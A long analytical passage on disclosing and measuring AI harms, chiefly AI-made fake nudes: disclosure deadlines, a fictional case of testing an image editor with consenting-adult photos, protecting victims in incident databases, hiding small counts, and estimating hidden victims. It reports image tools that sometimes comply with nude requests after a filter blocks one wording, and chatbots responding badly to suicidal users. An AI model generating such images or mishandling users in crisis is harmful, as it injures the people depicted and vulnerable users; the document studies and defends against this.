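Project Zero already divides its reports in a similar way. Willis (2025) announced that about a week after reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but hold back technical details that could help an attacker. An early notice about an image tool needs more care, because "this editor makes nudes" may be all an abuser needs to know. The notice could include the product and the deadline but leave out the kind of harm.

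Separating details of the system from details of the victim lets her help expose a product without exposing herself. This works best if the coordinator reproduces the problem with a photograph of a consenting adult and publishes the result instead of the victim's account. The evidence then doesn't depend on her, so she can withdraw without ending the case. If the image shows a child, testers can't run this test, and the coordinator has to rely on the police or a body with legal permission to handle such material.

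Image generators can refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time, so one test is not enough. For one kind of attack on AI agents, OpenAI accepts only reports of problems that occur in at least half of attempts. That threshold would be far too high for fake nudes. If an image editor complies with one request in ten, and the attempts are independent, an abuser who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one image.

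The public part should include the date the coordinator told the company. Software records often lack this date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks and found no published date for the report to the vendor, so outsiders cannot calculate how long those vendors took to respond. For AI harms, the date would show whether a company acted within days or waited for the deadline.

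Facts about the system can still identify the victim. If an app has 200 users and the public entry says that someone made the image on May 4, the person who made it may realise who complained, so the date belongs in the private part. The company may also object that it can't answer an accusation without seeing the image. A coordinator can mostly address this objection by showing the company the test and publishing its reply, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements. Finding the account that made the image is harder, and the victim may have to decide whether finding it is worth giving the company more information.

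### A fictional case

Suppose a nurse called Lena sees a fake nude of herself on a colleague's phone. A mark in the corner shows that it was made with ordinary photo-editing software. She contacts a hypothetical coordinator with a 45-day deadline.

| Day | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lena says which app made the image and what kind of image it is. She gets a case number and a PIN, and does not give her name or workplace. | Nothing |
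| 3 | Using a photograph of a consenting adult, a tester gets the editor to make a nude in 6 of 20 attempts. The coordinator reports this to the company. | Nothing |
| 10 | The coordinator opens a public entry. | An identifier, the company, the product and the deadline |
| 18 | The company has not answered for 15 days, so the coordinator contacts the app stores and a regulator. | Nothing new |
| 30 | The company blocks the wording that the tester used. A slightly different request still works in 2 of 20 attempts. | Nothing new |
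| 48 | The deadline passes, 45 days after the report to the company. | The kind of harm, the dates, the test results and the company's reply, but no wording that works |

The coordinator and the company may disagree about whether the problem is fixed by day 48. Project Zero had so many such disputes that it now publishes on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Here the coordinator can report both test results, so readers can see that the editor improved but still sometimes makes nudes.

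On day 60 a journalist asks to interview the victim. The coordinator leaves Lena a message that she can read with her PIN, and Lena declines the interview. The journalist can still write about the tests. The colleague who made the image might see the public entry and suspect Lena, but a popular image editor has many users who could have complained.

If the tester had never managed to make a nude, the coordinator would have had only Lena's account and the mark in the corner. The coordinator could have told the company privately and kept the report sealed until someone else reported the same editor. Publishing her account as an unconfirmed allegation would have required her consent, because it would have drawn attention to her experience rather than to a test.

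None of this removes the image from her colleague's phone, so Lena may still need the police, her employer or a lawyer.

### Whether naming a tool brings it more users

Naming a photo editor that millions of people already use is unlikely to bring it many new customers. The risk is greater for a little-known site that exists to make fake nudes.

Traffic to one such site, Clothoff, is consistent with this fear. Indicator, a publication about online deception, calls it one of the "nudifiers" that public reporting mentions most often. Its main web address had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. But reporters also write more about sites that are already growing, and some visits may have moved from Clothoff's other addresses. Ten of the leading nudifier sites together had just over 10 million visits that month, only 4% more than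 six months earlier. If Clothoff was among them, it gained more visits than the group as a whole, which suggests that some of its new visitors switched from rivals.

Advertising probably matters more than news for some sites. One nudifier got about 90% of its traffic from Meta's platforms, where it bought thousands of advertisements, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. Searches and links from news sites could have supplied at most the other 10%. 404 Media also reports that bots advertising one of these tools probably caused a 2023 jump in posts about them on X.

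Leaving out the name of a "nudify" app may not hide it very well. Fortune (2023) found that one such app had paid for sponsored content on YouTube and came up first in a search for "nudify". A reader who learned only that word from an article that didn't name the app could still have found it.

A better test would compare articles that name a tool with similar articles that don't. Researchers could track daily visits and searches for each tool before and after publication, excluding visits from advertisements. Even then, the number of visits would not show the number of victims, since some readers will look at the site out of curiosity and never upload a photograph.

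Publicity has sometimes led larger companies to act. After reporters asked about undressing apps in December 2023, Meta began blocking related search words, according to Bloomberg's *Apps that use AI to undress women in photos soaring in use* (2023). Google told reporters it was removing advertisements that broke its rules. The reporters got these responses by asking questions before they published, much as a researcher sends a private report with a short deadline. But neither company made the apps, and blocking a few words did not solve the problem for long, since many advertisements for such apps later appeared on Meta's platforms.

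A private report to a site's payment processor should usually come before publicity, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a month, and losing its payment processor would halve that for six months, preventing 300,000 visits. If a private report has a 20% chance of persuading the processor to drop the site, it prevents 60,000 visits on average. If publicity raises the chance to 25% but attracts 20,000 visits from curious people, it prevents 55,000 on average, slightly fewer than the private report. If the processor ignores the private report, naming the site still reduces visits on average as long as publicity has more than about a 7% chance of persuading it to drop the site.

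## Writing public records and totals that do not identify victims

Even if a coordinator keeps a victim's details out of its own notice, someone else's record of the case may include them. A tracker entry that gives the school, the month and the kind of image may let classmates identify her, and an article attached to the entry may name her. Published totals can also identify people when the numbers are small.

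### Names in the AI Incident Database

Each record in the AI Incident Database lists the harmed parties. In their current guide, dated October 1, 2026, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to start with a class of people, such as "elderly scam victims", and to add a person's name only if it materially improves the record. They favour anonymity when a source names someone only incidentally, and consider naming more appropriate when a person is central to the event or has chosen to speak publicly as a plaintiff, whistleblower or campaigner.

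An editor could read "central to the event" as permission to name every victim of a sexual deepfake, because the person shown is always central to it. The test of whether a name improves the record should usually prevent this, since knowing who is in the picture doesn't help readers understand how someone made it. For private people, it would be safer to ask only whether the victim has chosen to be named.

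The AI Incident Database's *Victims of deepfake abuse* page includes some older records that name victims. One concerns fake pornography of women who stream online. Its description names nobody, but its list of harmed parties includes four streamers by name or online handle. They were already well known, so naming them may fit the rule. Another record, about fake nudes at a New Jersey high school, names a pupil who later campaigned with her mother for new laws. She clearly fits the exception for campaigners, but she may feel differently about being named when she is 30.

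The quick instructions tell editors to stop and consult the detailed guide if a record might name a minor or a vulnerable person, but the detailed guide has no specific rule on minors. It does not tell editors whether a child can consent to being named, whether a parent can consent for her, or what to do if she changes her mind as an adult.

A record can identify a victim even if it leaves out their name. Editors should choose the narrowest class that fits, but a very narrow class can point to one person. One tag in the database describes an unnamed university professor and names the man who targeted them. The professor's colleagues could probably work out who the professor is. The tag "university staff" would have been nearly as informative for researchers.

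### Names in the attached articles

Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to keep the complete text of each source. Editors may remove advertisements and menus but must not silently rewrite the story. Readers can then check a record against its evidence even if the original page disappears. However, the database can also end up storing an article that names a victim whose name the editor left out of the record. The guide warns researchers not to identify private victims just because a source or database entry names them.

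If a newspaper agrees to remove a victim's name from an old story, the AI Incident Database may still have the earlier text. The database also offers snapshots for download, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Deleting a name from the database's website does not delete it from copies that people have already downloaded.

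The guide has no procedure for a victim who wants her name removed. Editors can correct errors, revise tags and add later developments. They can also reclassify or remove a record if new evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved. But none of this helps a victim who objects to being identifiable in an accurate record.

The AI Incident Database's *Privacy Policy* describes rights under European and Californian law to have personal data corrected or deleted. It is mainly about visitors and contributors, and does not mention people named in attached articles. A victim in Europe could still ask for deletion, but might not succeed because European law makes exceptions for journalism and archives.

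Editors could replace a private victim's name in the stored text with a visible note such as "name removed". The guide forbids silent rewriting, but the note would disclose the change. Researchers would rarely need the name. The newspaper's page might still show it, but the database no longer would.

### Machine summaries and submission forms

The OECD says it uses a language model to write the title and summary of each event in its monitor from three articles. The articles come from different outlets, preferably high-ranking ones. The published method has no step for removing names.

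The summaries that the OECD's software writes can identify victims. The summary in *AI-Generated Deepfake Porn Causes Harm to German Women* gives the first names of two victims. They may have agreed to appear in the press, but the summary does not record whether they did. The OECD could instruct the model to replace the names of private victims with a general category and have a person check entries about sexual abuse. The software writes each summary when the OECD adds a case, so the summary would not automatically update if the newspaper later corrected its article.

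AIAAIC promises to handle reports sent through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, "in strict confidence". The form requires an email address and a real first and last name, so reports are confidential but not anonymous. It also requires links to published coverage or research about the incident, so a victim whose case has never been public cannot properly complete it. In practice, the promise therefore mostly protects people who report news about others.

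### One record for 60 victims

Between November 2023 and May 2024, two boys at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, used AI to make hundreds of sexual images of girls they knew. One victim's mother initially heard of about ten other victims, but the police later identified 60 in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Of these, 48 were pupils at the school and one was over 18. Scolforo (2026) reports in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* that the boys received probation in March 2026, after dozens of victims had described the images.

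The size of the case depends on what one counts.

| What someone counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 2 |
| Articles attached to the AI Incident Database's record | 8 |
| Victims | 60 |
| Images and videos | 347 |

The two OECD entries cover different stages of the case. *AI Deepfake Porn Scandal at US School* (2025) gives the number of images and victims, though its machine-written explanation wrongly describes all 60 victims as underage. *Teens Sentenced for AI-Generated Fake Nude Images of Classmates in Pennsylvania* (2026) covers the sentencing. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three trackers, they treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. Their method should merge the two entries, but it would still count 60 victims as one incident.

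The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1623* (2026) gives the number of victims in its description, but the statistics beside it have no field for it. They do include the number of attached articles, 8 for Lancaster and 57 for the New Jersey school case, but this mostly reflects how much attention each case received. A separate field for the number of victims, with the source and date of the estimate, would let an analyst report one incident and 60 victims without reading every description.

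An analyst searching for sexual abuse by type of harm could also miss the case, because software classified it mainly as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and nobody had corrected the label. An editor created the record on August 6, 2026, more than two and a half years after the abuse came to light, so copies of the database downloaded before that date do not include it.

One could instead write a separate record for each victim. Paeth and colleagues discuss this choice using the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. A single record shows that one policy caused these harms, but it hides how many families suffered. Separate records would show that number but repeat much of the same information.

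Separate records of sexual deepfakes would also increase the risk of publicity. Each would have to describe what happened to one girl, and details such as her age and the date could identify her. The Lancaster record uses only broad labels for the victims, such as "girls" and "minors". Combining cases therefore protects victims, provided the record includes the number of people it covers.

The record names the school, which makes the victims easier to identify. If 200 girls had attended during those months (an invented number), the 48 victims would be 24% of them, and anyone who knew that a woman was a pupil there at the time could estimate the chance that she was a victim at about one in four. The local press had already named the school, so omitting it would have protected the girls very little. For a case with three victims that only a small local paper had covered, "a school in Pennsylvania"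 would be a better description.

The database accepts one kind of case without outside coverage, a "variant", which is a separate event involving the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. In principle, a victim could add her case this way without going to the press. But Atherton and McGregor advise against calling an event a variant if the AI system in either case is unknown. The Lancaster record does not identify the tool, and many deepfake victims do not know what the abuser used.

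### Why hotline totals rarely count as incidents

Atherton and McGregor generally treat a study or total as an "issue" rather than an incident if it describes a pattern without identifying particular events. This excludes most of what hotlines and surveys find from the incident count. Editors need details of each event, which hotlines keep private to protect their callers, so the organisations that hear from the most frightened victims add very little to the count.

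"Issue" is also a misleading label for these totals. The guide defines an issue as alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected", but people who report synthetic images to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline are describing harm that has already occurred. A category for confirmed harm that the database cannot divide into separate events would be more accurate.

Counting totals as incidents would not help anyone compare harms. If each of NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 counted as an incident, they would far outnumber the roughly 1,500 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Counting the whole total as one incident would treat it as equal to a single lawyer's invented citation.

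Totals can also lead to double counting. A Lancaster victim who contacted a hotline would appear in both its total and the school's record, and nobody outside the hotline could remove the overlap. Editors cannot check from a total whether AI played a part in each case. Totals also leave out how each failure happened, and the database exists partly to help people prevent similar ones.

The database has sometimes included patterns. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that it indexed harms spread across society as incidents, although these were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. It still has one record for a finding that deepfakes had targeted one in six US congresswomen, and another for a surge of sexual deepfakes in South Korea. Counting a national surge as one incident is hardly better than leaving it out, because the surge then looks no larger than one student's deepfake of a classmate.

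A victims' service can sometimes get a group of cases into the incident count without describing any one of them. The guide allows for a "bounded episode". For example, a hotline could state publicly that between March and May, at least 40 pupils in one county reported fake nudes made with the same app. That gives an editor the place, period, tool and group harmed. A yearly national total would not normally qualify. Narrower boundaries make victims easier to identify, so this works best when an episode has many victims.

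For everything else, a tracker could publish totals from services such as hotlines next to its own incident count, without adding them together. It would need to give the period and place for each total, whether it counts people, reports or images, and how the service decided that AI was involved. A ministry could then see, for example, that the tracker had ten incidents of one kind in a year when a hotline received 600 reports of the same kind. The ministry could not calculate a reporting rate from those two numbers, but it would know not to treat the ten as the size of the problem.

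### Incidents involving children

When others report on a victim's behalf, the victim's own account can be lost. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 child-related incidents, all of which came through third parties such as journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. They acknowledge that their collection contains no child's own account of the harm.

They classified the main harm to the child as sexualisation or sexual exploitation in 447 incidents, about a third of the total, and as emotional distress in only 36. The second figure may leave out many distressed children, because each incident could have only one main harm. Fake nudes counted as harm to dignity and identity because of how they presented the child to other people, but a girl asked about the same event might have said the worst part was going back to school. In 112 cases, the coverage did not contain enough information to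 classify the harm to the child.

Services such as Report Remove, which already hear from children directly, could ask them a few standard questions about the effects of fake nudes, with suitable consent, and publish only the totals. Researchers would learn how children describe the harm, and no child would have to appear in a news story. Asking the press to interview more children would be a poor solution, because a journalist may have very good reasons not to quote a 13-year-old on this subject.

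Jiao and colleagues want governments to require reports on AI incidents involving children. The reports would include the child's age band, the setting, whether the AI system depicted the child, whether the child had used it, and the kind of company that provided it. Together, these facts might identify a child, even though none does so alone. A form with four age bands, five settings, three kinds of company and the two yes-or-no questions would allow 240 combinations, so in a county with 14 cases, most children could easily have a combination that no other child shares. Publishing a separate total for each question would be much safer than publishing every combination.

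### Hiding small numbers

Suppose a county with three schools reports 14 cases of fake nudes. It publishes 6 for School A and 5 for School B, but hides the number for School C because its policy is to hide any count from 1 to 4. Readers can still work out that School C had 3 cases by subtracting the other two counts from the total.

Even when a small published total includes no names, the person a victim fears most may be the reader best able to work out who reported. If the total for School C is 3, a boy who made images of exactly three girls there could conclude that all three had reported him. If he had targeted only one girl and the total rose from 0 to 1, he would have good reason to suspect her.

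Hiding small counts is called suppression, and it usually requires hiding at least one larger count as well. The table shows what an outsider could work out about School C, assuming the county always publishes zeros when it gives figures for each school.

| What the county publishes | Possible number at School C |
|---|---|
| Total of 14, School A 6, School B 5 | 3 |
| Total of 14, School A 6 | 1 to 7 |
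| School A 6, School B 5, no total | 1 to 4 |
| Total of 14 only | 0 to 14 |

If the county also hides School B's number, the table shows only that the two schools had 8 cases between them. Most readers then can't work out School C's number, but School B's head teacher can, because they know that 5 of the 8 cases are at their school. Anyone else can too if the police publish School B's number separately. Before releasing a table, the county should check what other organisations have published and what its own earlier tables reveal. If the county's total was 13 last week and is 14 today, everyone can see that there is one new case.

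Suppression can also cause underreporting. If 100 schools have three cases each and the county hides every count, someone who adds up the visible numbers gets zero instead of 300. This affects small schools and rural areas most, because their counts are usually low. The county should mark hidden counts so that nobody mistakes them for zeros. It should also publish the total of 300, which is safe because it combines so many hidden counts.

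Using coarser groups is often simpler. The county can publish one figure for all its schools, or combine three years instead of releasing monthly numbers. The Revenge Porn Helpline's national total of 63 reports of synthetic images identifies nobody. If the helpline split that total across 12 regions and four age groups, the average group would contain 1.3 reports. Coarse groups can hide a local outbreak, so the helpline might still need to warn a particular school privately.

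### Adding random noise to totals

A service can also add a random number to each total before publishing it. These numbers are often drawn from a Laplace distribution, which produces mostly small changes and a few larger ones. Suppose they average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.8, so they typically change a total by about that much. The table gives the range in which the published total would fall 95% of the time.

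| True count | Usual range of the published number | Standard deviation as a share of the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 93% |
| 14 | 8 to 20 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 2,994 to 3,006 | 0.09% |

Because the noise makes the count for one small school unusable but barely affects a national total, a service could use it for large tables and publish nothing for individual schools.

Noise limits what an offender can learn even if he knows about every other case. With this amount of noise, any published number is at most about 1.65 times as likely if a particular girl reported as if she did not. If he thought there was a 50% chance that she had reported, the published number could raise his estimate to at most about 62%. This assumes she adds only one case to the total. If she could add three by reporting three images, the service would need three times as much noise for the same protection.

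Hard garbling is similar, but it changes individual answers instead of the total. In the earlier example of a 1,000-person survey, garbling with independent flips typically moved the estimate by about 15 people, compared with 2.8 when noise is added only to the total. The second method is much more accurate, but the service has to store the true answers, so it suits hotlines that victims already trust.

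The service must draw the noise for each number once and reuse the result every time it publishes that number, until the period the number covers changes. If it released School C's count nine times with fresh noise, a reader could average the nine versions, which would reduce the noise's standard deviation to about 0.9 and make the true count of 3 fairly easy to guess.

Replacing negative totals with zero because they look odd can add cases that never happened. With this amount of noise, a school with no cases would have an average published count of about 1 if every negative number were changed to zero. A reader who added up the figures for 200 such schools would find about 200 nonexistent cases. The service should keep the negative numbers in the data file and explain them. It should calculate the county total from the true counts, then add noise to that total once.

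## Telling more harm from more reporting

Suppose 10,000 people become victims of fake nudes in one year and 1% of them contact a hotline, which records 100 reports. The next year the hotline opens a confidential web form. The share of victims who report doubles to 2%, while the number of victims falls to 9,000, so the hotline records 180 reports. Reports have risen by 80% although the number of victims has fallen by 10%.

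If the reporting rate had stayed at 1%, the hotline would have recorded 90 reports in the second year. It would still have missed 99% of victims, but it would have shown the 10% fall correctly. A low reporting rate does not distort a trend if it stays constant. Making reporting safer raises the rate, so the problem may appear to be growing when a hotline improves its service.

Harm can also grow simply because more people use a tool. The number of records is the product of three things:

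recorded cases = scale of use × harm per use × reporting rate

Scale of use is the number of people or decisions an AI system affects. Suppose people edited 1 million photographs with AI in the first year and 2 million in the second. The tools would then have harmed 10 people per 1,000 edits in the first year and 4.5 in the second. An engineer checking whether safeguards work needs those rates, while a helpline planning its staffing needs the number of victims, and neither figure can be worked out from the 180 reports alone.

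### How #MeToo changed reporting

Publicity about abuse in general can encourage victims to come forward, even if they fear publicity about themselves. In October 2017, after allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, the #MeToo movement spread across social media within days. Levy and Mattsson (2024), in *The Effects of Social Movements*, collected quarterly police figures from 31 mostly rich countries. They compared sex crimes with other crimes, before and after the movement began, in countries where it was strong and where it was weak. Where the movement was strong, it raised the number of sex crimes reported to the police by about 10% in the first six months. In their latest version, Levy and Mattsson (2025) find that the effect lasted until their data ended, 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

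More crime could also have produced more reports. To rule this out, Levy and Mattsson used police records from eight US cities that give the dates each crime was committed and reported. After October 2017, reports of crimes committed before then rose, which an increase in crime after that date can't explain. Reports made more than 30 days after the crime rose by 19%, compared with 7% for quicker ones. In surveys at 21 US universities, the share of sexual assaults that students reported to a university programme also rose, by about 5 percentage points between 2015 and 2019, while assaults became less common. The surveys had no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the police records.

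Levy and Mattsson think victims reported more because people had come to see sexual misconduct as more serious and widespread. They found no evidence that stigma had fallen or that victims expected a better response from the authorities. Under the earlier reporting rule, this change in perception would raise the benefit of reporting but not change the loss from being identified. A 10% larger benefit raises the limit in the starting case only from 10 to 11.5, so a victim who would lose 60 would still not report. A wave of publicity may therefore bring in many new reports but hardly any from the people with the most to lose.

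*Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence* (Gauthier, 2025) estimates both the reporting rate and the number of crimes from the delays between crimes and reports. It uses data on about 110,000 sex crimes reported in New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Cincinnati between 2011 and 2019. If reports of old crimes arrive faster than past delays would predict, victims must have become more willing to report. Reports rose by about 50% over the period, but Gauthier estimates that the number of crimes fell by about 35% and that the share of victims who eventually report more than doubled. Much of that increase came before #MeToo.

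The size of these changes depends on the share of victims who would never have reported, which police files cannot show. Gauthier assumes it was 70% in 2011. Assuming 60% or 80% gives the same general pattern but different amounts. The estimated reporting rate for 2019 is above 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the US victimisation survey, where reporting stayed fairly stable after #MeToo and sex crime increased. Gauthier takes the conflict as a reason to doubt the survey, but it is just as good a reason to doubt the model. Levy and Mattsson's finding about old crimes is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumption about people who never report.

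Delays also make the latest year look better than it was. Early in 2011, the police in Gauthier's four cities knew of fewer than 600 sex crimes committed that January, but by 2019 they knew of well over 1,000. AI incident trackers have the same problem, as the late recording of the Lancaster school case shows. A fair comparison allows the same delay for every year, for instance by counting only cases recorded within 12 months of the incident.

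A hotline can use old cases to check whether a rise in reports reflects more harm or more reporting. Suppose it expects 40 reports in 2026 about images made in 2024, based on past delays, and it receives 60. The number of images made in 2024 cannot have changed, so either more victims are willing to report or more of them have discovered the images. Asking victims when they found the images would help tell these explanations apart. The hotline should not assume that reports of new images rose by the same 50%, since #MeToo affected the reporting of old cases much more than recent ones.

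### Separate estimates of harm and use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging whether an AI harm is getting worse when the records are this unreliable. The analyst begins with a precise question, specifying who or what is at risk, what gives the harm a chance to happen, which event counts as harm, and the period. For example, "Are deepfakes getting worse?" is too vague, so the analyst might instead ask, "How many pupils at secondary schools in one county learn of a fake nude of themselves per school year?"

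The analyst then estimates harm and scale of use separately for two periods, with the best evidence available for each.

| Evidence | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Reads the number from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports |
| Partial sources | Combines several incomplete figures into one estimate |
| Expert judgement | Asks specialists for a plausible range |
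| Too weak | Gives no estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree |

If both estimates are good enough, the directions of change give one of four labels.

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

A harm labeled "mitigating" may still hurt more people every year, because use can grow faster than safety improves. If the evidence doesn't establish a direction, the analyst calls the harm unclassifiable.

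Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. That is true of the hotline whose rate stayed at 1%. But a court ruling on pseudonyms, a new anonymous service or a harassment campaign against women who complain could each change the publicity risk, and therefore how many victims report, within months.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case concerns conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations a chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

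Their software found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each about one person's suicide, so the harm count was 2. The 12 entries for 2025 gave a count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken literally, these counts mean that harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

Two entries produced almost the whole increase. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The other covered an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Three of the other entries described safety tests, one reported a warning from the American Psychological Association, and six described individual people, up from two. If OpenAI had published its statement a year earlier, the same method might have shown a huge fall. The database's guide generally excludes totals like OpenAI's from the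 incident count, and this case is a good reason to do so.

Even the rise from two to six is weak evidence. The software is supposed to report no trend when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. The OECD monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, the harm count was one in 2024 and four in 2025.

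They therefore built a separate estimate from company figures and surveys:

1. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
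3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiplying these month by month gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of bad conversations rose by about 70%, while their share of all relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues label this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they give that label a weight of 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

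This is far more informative than the jump from 2 to at least 10,014, but the fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, because the number of conversations appears in both the harm estimate and the use estimate and cancels out when one is divided by the other. OpenAI also ran those tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. Other companies' chatbots, including the companion apps popular with teenagers, may not have improved at the same pace.

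### Harms with better and worse evidence

Autonomous vehicles are easier to judge because US companies must report certain crashes, whether or not anyone complains. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but the "mitigating" label gets a weight of 91%.

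Counts of deepfake investment scams depend on victims reporting them. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggests that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Multiplying each year's complaints by about 20 gives a more realistic total, but it can't show whether fraud increased or victims became more willing to complain, because it assumes the same reporting rate in both years. Mengesha and colleagues left deepfake investment scams unclassified, along with wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors and AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. For sexual deepfakes, they recommend surveys and data from platforms instead of incident records.

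*Underwriting the Agent Economy* applies a similar comparison to frontier AI as a whole. Its index of incidents, which combines tracker entries, lawsuits and two companies' moderation figures, grew about fourfold between 2023 and 2025. Its index of use grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Less reporting could explain the whole fall only if the share of harms reaching the index had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level. That seems unlikely for AI harms in general, but for a single harm that victims rarely report, the index offers very little evidence either way.

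### Estimating from overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how many people are missing from both. Suppose a hotline knows of 400 victims, the police know of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The hotline has therefore heard from 30 of the 150 people known to the police, or 20%. If it has heard from 20% of all victims too, there are 400 / 0.2 = 2,000 of them. The general formula, which biologists first used to count fish, is

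estimated total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

The two lists contain 520 different people, so the formula implies that another 1,480 victims are on neither.

Suppose another 8,000 victims would never contact the hotline or the police. The real total is 10,000, but both lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 2,000. The formula covers only people who had some chance of appearing on the lists. *Heterogeneity in capture-recapture* (Johndrow, 2019) proposes estimating just this "observable" population. For harms with a high publicity risk, most victims may fall outside it.

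The estimate is also inaccurate if contact with one service makes contact with the other more or less likely. In the table, the hotline always has records of 400 people.

| Situation | Known to police | On both lists | Estimate | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The services work independently | 150 | 30 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The hotline persuades 30 more callers to go to the police | 180 | 60 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
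| Help from the hotline leads 15 callers not to go to the police | 135 | 15 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| Staff fail to recognise 15 people as being on both lists | 150 | 15 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Another 8,000 victims never contact either service | 150 | 30 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Matching errors are a particular problem for services that protect victims well. StopNCII does not know its users' names, so nobody can match its cases with police files. A hotline that keeps names would have to share them with the police or a researcher to match its cases, and the combined list would endanger the victims if it leaked.

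The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that estimates deaths in conflicts, warns in *Multiple Systems Estimation* that two lists are usually not enough, because the services that keep them influence each other. With three or more lists, HRDAG can model some of those influences. The British government used six lists to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in 2013. Silverman, who produced that estimate, later found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers.

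The British lists named 2,744 potential victims. In the data reproduced in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021), which combine the police and National Crime Agency lists, only 221 of those people appear on more than one list. The estimate of how many victims are missing from every list depends on which lists those 221 appear on. Binette and Steorts also repeat a warning that the link between the people on the lists and the people on none "can neither be learned from data nor tested". Adding lists does not remove that problem. A third list from school counsellors would help count pupils who avoid the police but confide in a counsellor, though it would reveal nothing about pupils who tell no adult.

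Research on trafficking suggests that estimates based on the overlap between agencies' records can be far too low. CenHTRO, a research centre at the University of Georgia, notes that hidden populations often avoid the agencies that keep these records, which makes the estimates too low. *Estimating Unidentified Sex Trafficking in the Child Welfare Population*, by Tueller, Gibbs and Kluckman, examined children whom one US state had investigated for maltreatment. The overlap method suggested that 3.3% were victims of sex trafficking, while a different statistical model put the share at 17.2%. The researchers expected the overlap method to give too low a figure, but the higher figure may also be wrong because it too depends on a model.

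Comparing two AI incident trackers in this way would be worse still. If each held 100 cases and 80 were in both, the formula would give a total of 125, which suggests that the trackers had together missed only five. But they would overlap mostly because they drew on the same news reports. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a combined dataset of aviation accidents, abandoned a similar plan because its records already included the two collections it had planned to use as a check.

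### Counts that need no victim report

Researchers can avoid depending on the reporting rate by looking for the harmful material themselves. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, did this for members of the EU's 27 national parliaments. In July 2026, Shultz used Google to search for 5,872 members' names on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures or covert photographs of women, and did not download any images. The searches linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After adjusting for age, prominence and other factors, Shultz estimates that the odds of such a link were 33 times higher for women.

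Nobody in this audit had to come forward, so the gap between women and men cannot be due to women being more willing to report. In the RMIT survey, by contrast, more men than women said they had experienced AI-generated image abuse. The survey included threats and private images, whereas the audit covered what a Google search could find on public websites, and it studied politicians, who are not typical of the public.

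The 147 members include people for whom Shultz found no fake nudes online. Some appeared on pages that combined a biography and ordinary photographs with a link to a "nudify" app, so there may not have been a fake image of them yet. Others, including eight of the nine men, appeared only in old search results. A few images may have come from ordinary photo editing instead of AI.

Adult performers who share a politician's name could also have inflated the count. To test the method, Shultz searched for 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers. If the politicians' names matched performers as often, the searches would have produced about 410 false matches, far more than the 147 members in the results. The audit's accuracy therefore depends on its checks of who each page was about. The other 93 invented names produced nothing, which is good evidence that the websites do not generate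 a page for every name someone enters.

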